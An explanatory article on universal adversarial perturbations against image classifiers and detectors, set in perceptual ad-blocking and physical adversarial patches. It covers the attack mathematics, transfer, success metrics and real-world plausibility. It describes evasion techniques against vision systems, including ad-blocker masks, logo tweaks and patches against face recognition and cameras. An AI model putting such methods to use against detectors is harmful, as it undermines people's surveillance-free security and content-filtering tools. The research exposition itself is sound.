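# Universal adversarial attacks in two practical settings: perceptual ad-blocking and adversarial patches

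## What is a universal adversarial attack?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern that, added to almost any image, makes a computer-vision model give the wrong answer. An attacker computes it once and can reuse it on images that weren't used to compute it, whereas an ordinary, per-input attack requires a new computation for each image. Researchers who argue that universal attacks are a practical danger often cite two settings, where the same techniques apply. One is perceptual ad-blocking, in which software recognises advertisements by how they look and website owners have a financial reason to make it fail. The other is the adversarial patch, a visible pattern that someone prints or pastes into a scene for a camera to pick up.

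### Classifiers, detectors and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture and names what it shows. The input is a list of numbers, with a value from 0 to 255 for each of red, green and blue at every pixel, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier outputs a second list, with one probability for each possible class. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) writes F(x) for the output list for a picture x, and takes the class with the largest probability as the model's answer, f(x) = arg max F(x). People call that largest probability the model's confidence, although a model can put 0.99 on a wrong answer. Training uses a loss function, which measures the mismatch between the output and the correct label as a single number. The training program adjusts the model's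 weights in small steps to reduce the loss over a large set of labelled images.

An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the surrounding software discards every box that scores below some threshold, say 0.5. To hide an object, an attacker has to lower the score of every box around it below the threshold. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers detectors harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker must defeat many boxes at different scales.

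An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but the model makes an error. Researchers had found such inputs for simple spam filters by 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name and showed the effect in deep image networks. In a teaching example from MIT, adding invisible noise to a photograph of a pig makes a classifier label it an airliner. *UniAda* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, includes a milder example in which the label changes from Labrador retriever, at 41.82% confidence, to Saluki, another breed of dog, at 27.46%. Most attack statistics on classifiers would count this as a full success, so high success rates can include mild errors. The study also shows a steering network whose output changes from 0.1° to 21°.

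Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain how tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift increases the total, which grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 1, m = 0.01 and n = 150,528, it grows by about 1,505. If all the weights have that size, shifts of random sign mostly cancel and typically move the total by only about 4. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to apply. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) extends the theoretical case to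 most convolutional networks, the type long standard for images.

### Limits on size

An attack with no size limit is trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture outright. Researchers therefore fix a budget, and they measure it in different ways. Consider a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels and two perturbations of it:

| Measure | Faint pattern: all 10,000 pixels shift by 10 | Small square: 400 pixels shift by 200 |
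|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | 10 | 200 |
| Euclidean length (root of the summed squares) | √(10,000 × 10²) = 1,000 | √(400 × 200²) = 4,000 |
| Area covered | 100% | 4% |

A limit of 10 on the largest change allows the faint pattern but not the square, while a limit of 5% on area does the reverse. Researchers write the per-pixel limit as ε, and ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale is the same as ε = 10/255 on a 0–1 scale. These measures are only rough proxies for what a person would notice.

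### Computing a perturbation for one image

The standard method is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, α is a step size and Π is the projection that enforces the limit. In practice the attacker proceeds as follows.

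1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit around it.
2. Run the model and compute the loss against the correct label. Then compute, for every pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower that loss. Training uses the same calculus to change the weights; the attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture.
3. Move every value by α in whichever direction raises the loss.
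4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from its original, or outside the range 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 10 and α = 4, and the gradient stays positive. The pixel goes to 124, then 128, then 132, and the projection returns it to 130. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to force one particular wrong answer by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising it for the correct one.

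Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step of size ε, called the fast gradient sign method, which is weaker than the repeated version. Mądry and colleagues restarted the repeated version from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, and the repeated version became the usual benchmark.

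Step 2 requires the model's weights. An attacker who can read them is called a white-box attacker, though NIST uses the term for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send the model inputs and collect its outputs.

### From one image to many

Going universal takes one alteration. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, state the attacker's problem as

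maximise (1/N) · Σ l(w, xᵢ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x₁ to x_N are training images, w denotes the weights, l is the loss on one image and δ is the perturbation, which all N images share. At each step the attacker draws a batch of images, adds δ to each, averages the gradients, moves δ and projects it back within the limit. If changing a pixel raises the loss on half the images and lowers it on the rest, the gradients roughly cancel. Over thousands of steps, δ accumulates changes that raise the loss on many images at once.

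The usual training loss has no upper bound, so one image with a very large loss can dominate the average. Suppose one perturbation produces a loss of 500 on one image and 0.1 on each of 99 others, for an average of 5.1. A second perturbation causes an error on all 100 images, with a loss of 4 on each. It is the better attack, but it ranks lower because its average is only 4. Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at a constant β. With a cap of 5, the averages become 0.15 and 4, so the second perturbation ranks higher.

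They tested a network that correctly classified 95.2% of clean images from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. With ε = 8, universal perturbations made with three different optimisers cut its accuracy to between 13.08% and 13.79%. A fourth optimiser, plain stochastic gradient descent, only cut it to 42.56%, so a defender who tried only that one would have thought the network's accuracy under attack was about three times as high as it was.

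These figures come from test images that the attacker had not used. Testing on new images matters most for universal attacks, because a pattern that works only on its training images is not universal. A universal pattern also usually has to change each image more than a per-input one does. Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 classes, per-input attacks often succeed with ε = 2, while universal attacks have typically used ε = 10.

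### The discovery, and a geometric explanation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues discovered universal perturbations in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at a computer-vision conference in 2017). Their algorithm predates the averaged loss. It starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through the training images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current perturbation already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that moves the image across the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches. It adds that change to the perturbation and projects the result back within the size limit. It repeats this process over the training images until enough of them change label.

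They built each perturbation from 10,000 training images and tested it on 50,000 others. With no pixel value changing by more than 10, it changed the label of 93.7% of the test images on the weakest of six networks and 77.8% on the strongest. Even a perturbation built from 500 training images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of labels on the GoogLeNet network. Later methods do better under the same limit. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original algorithm changes an average of 82.46% of labels across five classic networks, while its own method changes 95.92%. All five networks date from 2015 or earlier, so the comparison shows an improvement only on old models.

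At a Euclidean length of 2,000, where an average image has a length of about 50,000, random patterns changed the answer on 10% of images and the universal perturbation on 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reasoned that no single pattern could beat noise by so much if the decision boundary ran in unrelated directions near different images. They computed the shortest route across the boundary for each of many images and found that these routes could be described with far fewer independent directions than chance would give. A random pattern of length 2,000 built from the 100 most important of these directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images.

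Shared geometry therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, but 38% is some way below 85%, and the researchers offered it only as a partial explanation. The same group later proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary curves in certain ways. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the perturbation dominates the model's output and the photograph beneath it acts almost like noise. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) found that targeted universal patterns have properties closer to human perception than per-input ones do, including a tolerance for being shifted within the image. It also found that universal patterns carry a much weaker signal, which fits with their needing larger pixel changes.

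### Attacking a model one cannot read

A perturbation transfers if it also works on a model other than the one the attacker computed it on. Attackers usually train or download a substitute model and run a white-box attack on it, in the hope that the perturbation will transfer to the target. There is some evidence that this works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation on the network VGG-19, where it changed 77.8% of labels, and it still changed at least 53% on each of five other networks. A perturbation computed on ResNet-152 changed 84.0% of labels on that network and between 45.5% and 50.5% on the others.

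However, those networks had all learned from the same images and the same 1,000 labels, and a real attacker may know neither. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found the same overlap throughout the literature and argue that it inflates the published rates. They collected about two million images from the web and trained substitute models on cleaned subsets. When the substitutes distinguished one class from everything else, the resulting attacks were much weaker but still lowered the accuracy of standard ImageNet models by an average of 10.66% to 20.51%, depending on how the perturbation was generated. This matters especially for physical attacks, because someone who puts a patch on a roadside structure may not know which model a passing car runs, as *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models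 for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out.

### Masks and patches

Universal perturbations of images come in two forms. An adversarial mask covers the whole picture but is faint, because the change to each pixel is limited. The attack on ad-blockers that examine a screenshot of an entire web page uses a mask. An adversarial patch covers a small region and can look like anything, as with the well-known sticker that makes classifiers label images "toaster". Co and colleagues show both forms on a photograph of a great white shark. The masked version looks like the same photograph and the patched version has an obvious coloured disc in it, but the classifier labels both "brain coral".

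A mask needs exact alignment with the pixels, which is easy inside a computer. A patch in front of a camera turns up in different places, at different sizes and angles, and in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, started from the observation that ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after minor changes of this sort. Their remedy, expectation over transformations, builds the changes into the calculation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of shifts, rotations, scalings and lighting changes, and maximises the average

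E over t drawn from T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) ]

minus a penalty for visible difference from the original. At each step the attacker samples some transformations, applies them to the current image x′, and averages the gradients.

Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 such images, each with a random target class, and applied 1,000 random distortions to each. On average, the classifier gave the target label to 96.4% of the distorted versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The classifier labeled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and labeled it "turtle" in two. Here too, a wider range of transformations requires a larger perturbation.

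The turtle is robust but not universal in the sense above, because its pattern belongs to one object. A patch that works in any scene needs to be optimized over both averages, one over views and one over images. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for this. For each training image, they paste the patch at a random location, angle and scale, then update it with the averaged gradient. The formula is almost the same as the mask's, but it has no projection because there is no limit on how far a patch's pixels may change.

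### Counting successes

Co and colleagues use two rates. The universal evasion rate is the share of images whose answer is wrong once the perturbation is in place. The targeted success rate is the share whose answer is the attacker's chosen class. Suppose the target is "jigsaw puzzle" and the test set has ten images:

| Image | True class | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | dog | jigsaw puzzle |
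| 2 | bus | bus | jigsaw puzzle |
| 3 | pizza | pizza | jigsaw puzzle |
| 4 | piano | piano | jigsaw puzzle |
| 5 | owl | owl | jigsaw puzzle |
| 6 | ship | ship | brain coral |
| 7 | clock | clock | brain coral |
| 8 | chair | chair | chair |
| 9 | wolf | husky | husky |
| 10 | jigsaw puzzle | jigsaw puzzle | jigsaw puzzle |

After the attack, the model mislabels images 1 to 7 and image 9, so the universal evasion rate is 8/10 (80%). It labels images 1 to 5 and image 10 "jigsaw puzzle", so the targeted success rate is 6/10 (60%). Both rates overstate the attack's effect. The evasion rate includes the wolf, which the model already got wrong, and the targeted rate includes image 10, which really is a jigsaw puzzle. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead counted images whose labels changed, which gives 7/10 here.

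On real models the difference can be large. The network that Co and colleagues attacked classifies 76.13% of clean ImageNet images correctly, so a perturbation that had no effect would still have a universal evasion rate of 23.87%. Its targeted success rate would be much lower, about one in a thousand on ImageNet's evenly balanced classes. Targeted rates also vary with the target. At ε = 10, the success rates of masks aimed at five different classes ranged from 70.60% for "palace" to 86.33% for "jigsaw puzzle".

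## Why would a real attacker need a universal perturbation?

An attacker needs a universal perturbation when they can't know what the model is about to see, or can't alter all of it. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that a per-input attack assumes the attacker knows the input in advance, computes a perturbation for it in real time, and combines the two exactly before the model processes the result. A researcher can do all of this with stored test images, but Xu and Singh argue that attackers in many real applications can't. Both a website publisher and a person carrying a printed patch face these limits.

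### The page that nobody knows in advance

Publishers often leave an ad network to fill the ad spaces on their pages. The ad typically arrives in an iframe, a frame within the page that loads its content from another site, and the browser's security rules stop the publisher's code from reading or changing that content. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) examined how this affects an attack on a page-based ad-blocker, whose model receives a screenshot of the whole page. The publisher and the ad network each supply part of the screenshot, and neither knows precisely what the other will supply. The screenshot doesn't exist until the page loads, and even then the publisher's code can't read the ad in it.

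Suppose a site has 10,000 pages, each with one advertising space, and the ad network has 500 ads. That makes 5 million combinations. If each combination needed its own perturbation, and each perturbation took ten seconds to compute, one machine would need about 19 months to compute them all. Every new ad would add 10,000 combinations, and every new page would add 500. With two advertising spaces per page, there would be 2.5 billion combinations.

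Even a publisher that did all this computing wouldn't know which perturbation to use, because it couldn't tell which ad had arrived. One mask that works on most combinations solves both problems. Tramèr and colleagues call separate perturbations for every ad and website intractable, and they built a single 20-kilobyte mask that publishers can lay over any page.

The ad network has the opposite problem, since it knows its ads but not the pages around them. Tramèr and colleagues found it hard to make one perturbation that protected every ad on every website, so they settled for one that protected all the ads on a single site.

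Whether an attacker needs a universal perturbation also depends on how the ad-blocker works. Some ad-blockers cut the page up and classify each ad image separately. The ad network knows and controls the entire input to these ad-blockers, so it can run an ordinary per-input attack once for each of its 500 ads.

### The scene that nobody controls

A person wearing a printed patch has even less control. If they walk past a camera for ten seconds and it records 30 frames a second, the model receives 300 different inputs, all with the same printed pattern. The wearer can't change any pixel outside the patch or compute a new pattern while walking.

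Xu and Singh consider a related attacker, who puts a transparent sticker on the camera. The sticker affects every picture, but the weather may change its contrast. To test whether ordinary universal perturbations survive such changes, they took one made for an ImageNet classifier and rotated it by random angles of up to 20°. None of the rotated copies fooled the classifier on enough images to count as universal. When they computed the perturbation by averaging over rotations as well as images, 69.9% of the rotated copies worked, and a more elaborate method of their own raised this to 93.2%. Xu and Singh ran these tests in simulation because they had no equipment for printing the stickers, but the results show that a perturbation can be universal across images and still be useless outside a computer.

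Physical attackers differ in how universal a pattern they need. An attacker who wants cars to misread one particular stop sign needs a pattern that works on that sign from every approach, but it doesn't have to work on other signs. Wearing the same shirt past any camera requires a pattern that works in a much wider range of conditions.

### Comparing the attackers

Attackers on the web have commercial motives. Tramèr and colleagues write that online advertising generates over $200 billion in value, and they assume that publishers and ad networks obey advertising rules and avoid annoying their readers. The motives for using patches vary more. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) lists published patches that target face recognition, driver assistance, automatic checkouts and person detectors.

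| | Publisher | Ad network | Person with a printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show ads, or find out who is blocking them | Show ads | Avoid recognition, cheat a checkout or mislead a car |
| Control over the input | The page, plus a faint mask over everything on it | The ads only | The area of the patch |
| Knowledge of the model | Full | Full | Usually little |
| What varies | The ads, the window size and scrolling | The surrounding page | The scene, angle, distance, light and camera |
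| Must people overlook the change? | Yes, or it spoils the page | Yes, or it spoils the ad | Only if someone is watching |
| Cost of reuse | Almost nothing: the same small file on every page | Almost nothing on one site, but a new computation for each further site | Another print, with no guarantee that it works on another model |

### Who can read the model?

Co and colleagues note that most universal attacks require the model's weights, and the two settings differ most in how easily an attacker can get them. An ad-blocker is a browser extension or part of the browser, so any model it runs is on the user's own machine. A publisher's engineers can install the ad-blocker, copy the weights and compute gradients offline for as long as they like, while the ad-blocker has to judge each page in close to real time on consumer hardware. Tramèr and colleagues consider this essentially the worst position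 for a visual classifier.

Scrambling the ad-blocker's code would give little protection, in their view, because the publisher could still query its own copy and train a substitute model on the answers. Moving the model to a server would keep the weights private, but the ad-blocker would then have to upload screenshots of the pages its users were reading.

A camera in a shop or on a street usually sends images to software that outsiders can't download, and often they can't see its output either. A person who walks past a surveillance camera can't tell whether the software detected them, so they can't test a patch and improve it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call such systems "invisible" to their users, and hence to attackers.

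Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, rate white-box evasion as impractical against the average company, since anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. They cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. But they make an exception for models that a company ships to its customers, such as the antivirus product Cylance. An attacker could recover a list of trusted text strings from Cylance and add those strings to malicious files.

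Ad-blockers clearly fall under this exception. Some camera systems may too, because anyone can buy a car or a home camera, and a skilled person might extract the model from it. Many vision systems also start from the same public networks, which makes part of their design easy to guess. For most cameras, though, the attacker has to hope that a patch computed on one model will also work on another.

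### Do attackers need hidden changes at all?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that small, hidden perturbations had much to do with security. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had earlier helped make such perturbations a standard research problem. The team reviewed well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a random image, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the model makes an error. They then looked for real attackers who work under these rules.

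The attackers they found had more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with obvious cropping. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design the image around it from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything. A group of people banned from a building by its guards can send whichever member, in whichever disguise, gets past both the software and the guards.

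Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which the changed image had to be indistinguishable from the original. They accepted that a subtle change often helps, because it can give the attacker deniability or more time before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different image.

The most common examples in the literature were also unconvincing. A driver who subtly alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it can expect a human to review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would work better, because the reviewer could not read it either.

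The rules matter because they determine what defenders prepare for. Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known handwritten-digit network that resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered the background pixels without limit but left the digits legible, the attack succeeded every time. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also worked, after a median of six tries, with no knowledge of the model. Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard rules apply to deployed vision models.

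Tramèr and colleagues replied that ad-blocking is the missing example and fits the standard rules perfectly. The attacker can read the model, and the user shouldn't notice the perturbation. The attacker also can't choose an easier input, because an ad network has to show the ads it has and can't keep drawing new ones until one gets through. Advertising law strengthens the reply, because the US Federal Trade Commission requires ads to be clearly recognisable, so a publisher can't evade the software by disguising an ad as an article. The publisher needs a page whose ads people can recognise but the software can't detect.

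I think this should be put more cautiously than "perfectly".

The reply succeeds on the attacker's access and choice of input, but it is weaker on invisibility. A publisher would presumably accept a mask that a few readers noticed if it brought in enough advertising income, so secrecy is more a strong preference than a fixed rule. The numerical limit on pixel changes is also a convenience. Tramèr and colleagues say small pixel changes are enough for invisibility, and they drop the limit when another trick works better. Against a simple program that recognises the AdChoices logo, an industry mark for ads, they added up to three transparent rows or columns of pixels to the logo. The logo looks the same on the page, but the program no longer recognises it. Their honeypots are new page elements, so they have no original to resemble.

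### Visible patches and cruder sabotage

A patch is visible, so the objection to hidden changes doesn't apply to it, but its visibility causes other problems. Raff and colleagues discuss a hat with a printed pattern that interferes with face recognition. Anyone who sees the hat may guess that the wearer is hiding something, and an operator could crop the pattern out of the picture. The pattern was also much less effective against other recognition models.

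The usual answer is that often nobody is watching. Gilmer and colleagues themselves accept that an attacker can wear anything if there are no guards. An attacker can also choose an object on which a pattern looks normal. For example, one research team printed a universal perturbation on a face mask. Neither answer helps if someone reviews the recording later. A patch is therefore more useful to someone who needs to get past an automated check once than to someone who needs to stay unidentified.

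Cruder sabotage is a more serious alternative. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and "tricks" every model. Covering the sign with a bag would also work. Designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing signs, because signs blow over in the wind. Raff and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, where someone who could tamper with a scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record.

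Whether the crude method is better depends on what the attacker wants. Passers-by can easily notice and report a fallen sign, whereas a sticker may stay up for weeks because it looks like ordinary vandalism. That matters to an attacker who wants repeated errors, but hardly at all to one who wants a single crash. A person avoiding a camera could cover their face, which may defeat face recognition but not software that looks for human figures.

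Publishers have the fewest crude options. They can't switch off a program in somebody else's browser. They can turn away visitors they detect using an ad-blocker, but then they lose those readers. They can also scramble the page's code, but that only works against ad-blockers that read the code, not those that analyze the rendered page. The objection that an attacker could use cruder sabotage instead is therefore strong for road signs but weak for perceptual ad-blocking.

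### Has anyone done it?

Publishers fight ad-blockers. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites used honeypots to detect them. Facebook kept rewriting the code behind its "Sponsored" label so that ad-blockers could not find it, and it hid fake labels in ordinary users' posts so that ad-blockers would remove the wrong content. None of these tactics requires computing a gradient. The researchers made the perturbations in the study themselves, and publishers could not have attacked the page-based ad-blocker they imitated, Adblock Plus's Sentinel, because it was unreleased. The study therefore establishes a motive and a method for such an attack, but it does not document one by a real publisher.

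Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning software detects phishing sites. In July 2022 alone, the software was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

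They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers take the route that requires the least effort, but they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether any of them compute gradients.

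An incident database can only include attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and a successful patch might look like an ordinary software error. A mask on a public website would be harder to conceal, because ad-blocker developers could find it in the page's code. The lack of evidence has persisted in at least one neighbouring field, network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of any concrete case.

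The closest thing to a patch in real hostile use comes from the war in Ukraine. *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, June 2026) reports that Russian military vehicles have appeared in vivid stripes, apparently to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. The stripes resemble the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint may work better than many people realise, because the vehicles no longer look like the classifier's training images. The phishing pages got through because of the same weakness, and attackers can exploit it without computing a pattern.

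The stripes do share the main advantage of a universal perturbation, since one design can go on many vehicles and needs no knowledge of the scene. They also share a drawback, which Gilmer and colleagues had explained: once a fixed attack is in use, the defender can collect examples of it and retrain. Humphreys expects any particular paint job to have a short life. Novak (2026) reported in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* that many people doubt the stripes work, because human operators still take part in the key decisions.

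## How do perceptual ad-blockers work, and does anyone use them?

Very few people use perceptual ad-blockers, although researchers and companies have built several working versions since 2017. The popular ad-blockers still depend on filter lists, which are long sets of rules about a page's code and the addresses it loads content from. Perceptual ad-blocking began as an attempt to avoid the weaknesses of those lists.

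### Filter lists and disguised code

Filter lists mainly contain network rules, which stop the browser from requesting something, and hiding rules, which remove something from view after the page arrives. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from EasyList, the best-known list. One rule blocks any request whose address contains ".com/doubleclick/", and another hides any container named "Ad3Right" in the page's code.

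Volunteers maintain EasyList by hand, and in 2015 they added about 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000. They have to keep updating the list because a site can easily escape a rule by moving the ad to a new address or renaming "Ad3Right" to something else, and its readers won't notice the change.

Facebook serves its own ads from the same place as its users' posts, so network rules are little help and ad-blockers have to identify the ads by their code and hide them. An ordinary hiding rule can select a container by its own name or by the names of the containers around it, but not by what is inside it. In August 2016 Facebook made the containers of ads and ordinary posts look identical in the code, so that they differed only in their contents. Two days later, Adblock Plus announced that EasyList's volunteers had found a way round this (Meyer, 2016, *Ad Blockers Claim They’ve Already Beaten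 Facebook’s Attempt to Stop Them*). Facebook then changed its code again, and Adblock Plus still couldn't block ads in the news feed when Storey and colleagues wrote in 2017. They say the change contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, worth about $1 billion a year, while desktop use was falling.

An ad-blocker can respond by searching each post for the word "Sponsored", as uBlock Origin did. Facebook answered by scrambling the code that produces the word. A site could, for example, give every letter its own element and add letters that the style sheet hides. A program searching the code would find "Skponwsorehd", while the reader saw "Sponsored". The trick has lasted. *Beyond Filter Lists* (Topciu, 2025), a study by a developer at the ad-blocking company AdGuard, includes a "Sponsored" label hidden in randomised code.

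### The argument from advertising law

Facebook can scramble the label but can't safely drop it, because US regulators require ads to be recognisable. The European Union has similar rules, and many ad companies also put the AdChoices logo in the corner of their ads. Storey and colleagues based their case for perceptual ad-blocking on these obligations. If an ad-blocker ignores the code and uses only what a person can see, a publisher can't defeat it by moving or renaming anything in the code. The publisher would have to change how the ad is labelled for readers, and for AdChoices the industry would have to approve a new standard.

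They concluded that the contest could end, though most people assumed it would go on forever. In their view, software could find every ad covered by a disclosure standard, as long as the standard was unambiguous and advertisers followed it. Perceptual ad-blocking would also take less work, because it needs only one module for each disclosure standard, whereas a filter list grows with the number of websites and advertising scripts. Their AdChoices module took 28 lines of code, plus a shared library of 578 lines.

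Storey and colleagues collected 173 ads from 20 news websites and found that 107 used AdChoices and 37 had no disclosure at all. Software that searches for disclosures will miss those 37, even if the law requires a disclosure. They expected the share of unlabelled ads to fall as the industry matured.

The bigger gap in the argument is that the law protects people's ability to recognise an ad, not a program's. The argument only works if the program perceives the page as a person does, and adversarial examples exist because vision models perceive images differently from people. Storey and colleagues considered that publishers might distort the label like the text in a CAPTCHA, but thought this would inconvenience readers too much, especially blind readers who use screen-reading software. A change too faint for readers to notice would avoid most of that inconvenience. They acknowledged that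 nobody had yet tested the method against determined publishers.

AdGuard's co-founder Andrey Meshkov was sceptical from the start, and his forecast has held up better than the original argument. In AdGuard's *The future of adblocking*, he predicted that publishers would easily get round the prototype. He argued that a proper visual ad-blocker would need a trained neural network, perhaps a different one for each language region. He expected it to take years to develop and to give ad-blockers another tool without ending their contest with publishers.

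### Ad-Highlighter: searching the page for logos

Tramèr and colleagues divide perceptual ad-blockers by whether they feed the classifier elements of the page's code, separate image frames, or a screenshot of the whole page. Ad-Highlighter, a prototype by Storey and colleagues, uses page elements. It extracts every image from the page's code and compares each one with stored copies of the AdChoices logo.

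The comparison uses a simple method called average hashing. The program shrinks the image to a small fixed size, then writes 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. For example, four pixels with brightnesses of 10, 200, 220 and 30 have an average of 115, so their hash is 0110. A slightly darker copy with brightnesses of 5, 190, 210 and 20 has the same hash, although every pixel is different. Two images match if their hashes differ in only a few places.

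Ad-Highlighter can also read the text in an image and look for something close to "AdChoices". If it needs more evidence, it can simulate a click on a link to check whether it leads to a page about advertising policy.

A match locates only the logo, so the ad-blocker needs another rule to find the ad. It usually selects the iframe around the logo, which it can then hide. The released version only highlighted ads, because the researchers wanted to avoid legal and ethical disputes about blocking them. It had about 30,000 users in 2017.

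In the researchers' own test on 100 news sites, Ad-Highlighter found 208 of 212 AdChoices ads and wrongly flagged three other frames. It also found all 50 ads in a sample from Facebook. It added about half a second to page loading with text reading switched off, because reading text took about another second per image.

The design still relies on the page's code to find images. If a publisher cuts the logo into pieces and displays them side by side, the reader sees a complete logo, but the program never finds one to match. Preventing publishers from evading the ad-blocker by changing the code therefore requires a model that works on the page as the browser draws it.

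### Percival: classifying each image

*PERCIVAL* (Din, Tigas and colleagues, 2019) puts the detector inside the browser. The browser must decode an image into pixels before drawing it, no matter how the site loads it, and Percival intercepts the pixels at that point. It scales the image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a small convolutional network that classifies it as an ad or not. If the network classifies it as an ad, Percival erases the pixels and leaves a blank space. Text that the page lays over the image remains, because Percival processes each image separately and not the finished page.

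The network occupies 1.76 MB and takes 11 milliseconds per image. Din and colleagues trained it on 63,000 images, half of them ads, collected by crawling popular websites over four months. They used EasyList to label the initial training set, trained the network on that set, and then used the network to label images from later crawls.

Percival's best-known result is an accuracy of 96.76% on 6,930 images from news websites. It found 95.72% of the ads, and 97.76% of the images it blocked were ads. The accuracy measures how well Percival reproduces EasyList's decisions, some of which were corrected by hand. This is good evidence that a small visual model can imitate a filter list on image ads, but it doesn't show that the model catches ads the list misses.

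Facebook is a better test of that, and the results were much weaker. Two people browsed with Percival for 35 days and saw 354 ads and 1,830 other items. Percival's accuracy was 92%, but a program that blocked nothing would have scored 84%. Percival missed 106 ads (30%) and blocked 68 items that weren't ads. It reliably caught the ads in the right-hand column, and most of its misses were in the news feed, where Facebook had defeated the filter lists. Language also mattered, as Meshkov had predicted. On Korean websites, only 54% of the images that Percival blocked were ads.

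Percival added a median of 178 milliseconds (4.55%) to page rendering time in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and 282 milliseconds (19.07%) in Brave, which has its own built-in ad-blocker. The paper's abstract gives only the Chromium percentage. Din and colleagues also tried letting the browser draw images while the network was still classifying them. This reduced the delay to 6 milliseconds or less on a test page with 100 images, but an ad could appear briefly before it vanished.

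### Sentinel: finding ads in a screenshot

Adblock Plus announced Sentinel, a page-based ad-blocker, in June 2018. In *Sentinel is Online*, Woolford (2018) invited users to send screenshots of their Facebook news feeds so the company could train a network on them. Sentinel's input contains none of the page's code, so scrambling the word "Sponsored" in that code makes no difference.

Sentinel used an object detector based on YOLOv3, according to Tramèr and colleagues. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes for each screenshot, and the software keeps those that score above 0.5. The ad-blocker can then cover each remaining box, or use the browser to find the page element at those coordinates and delete it.

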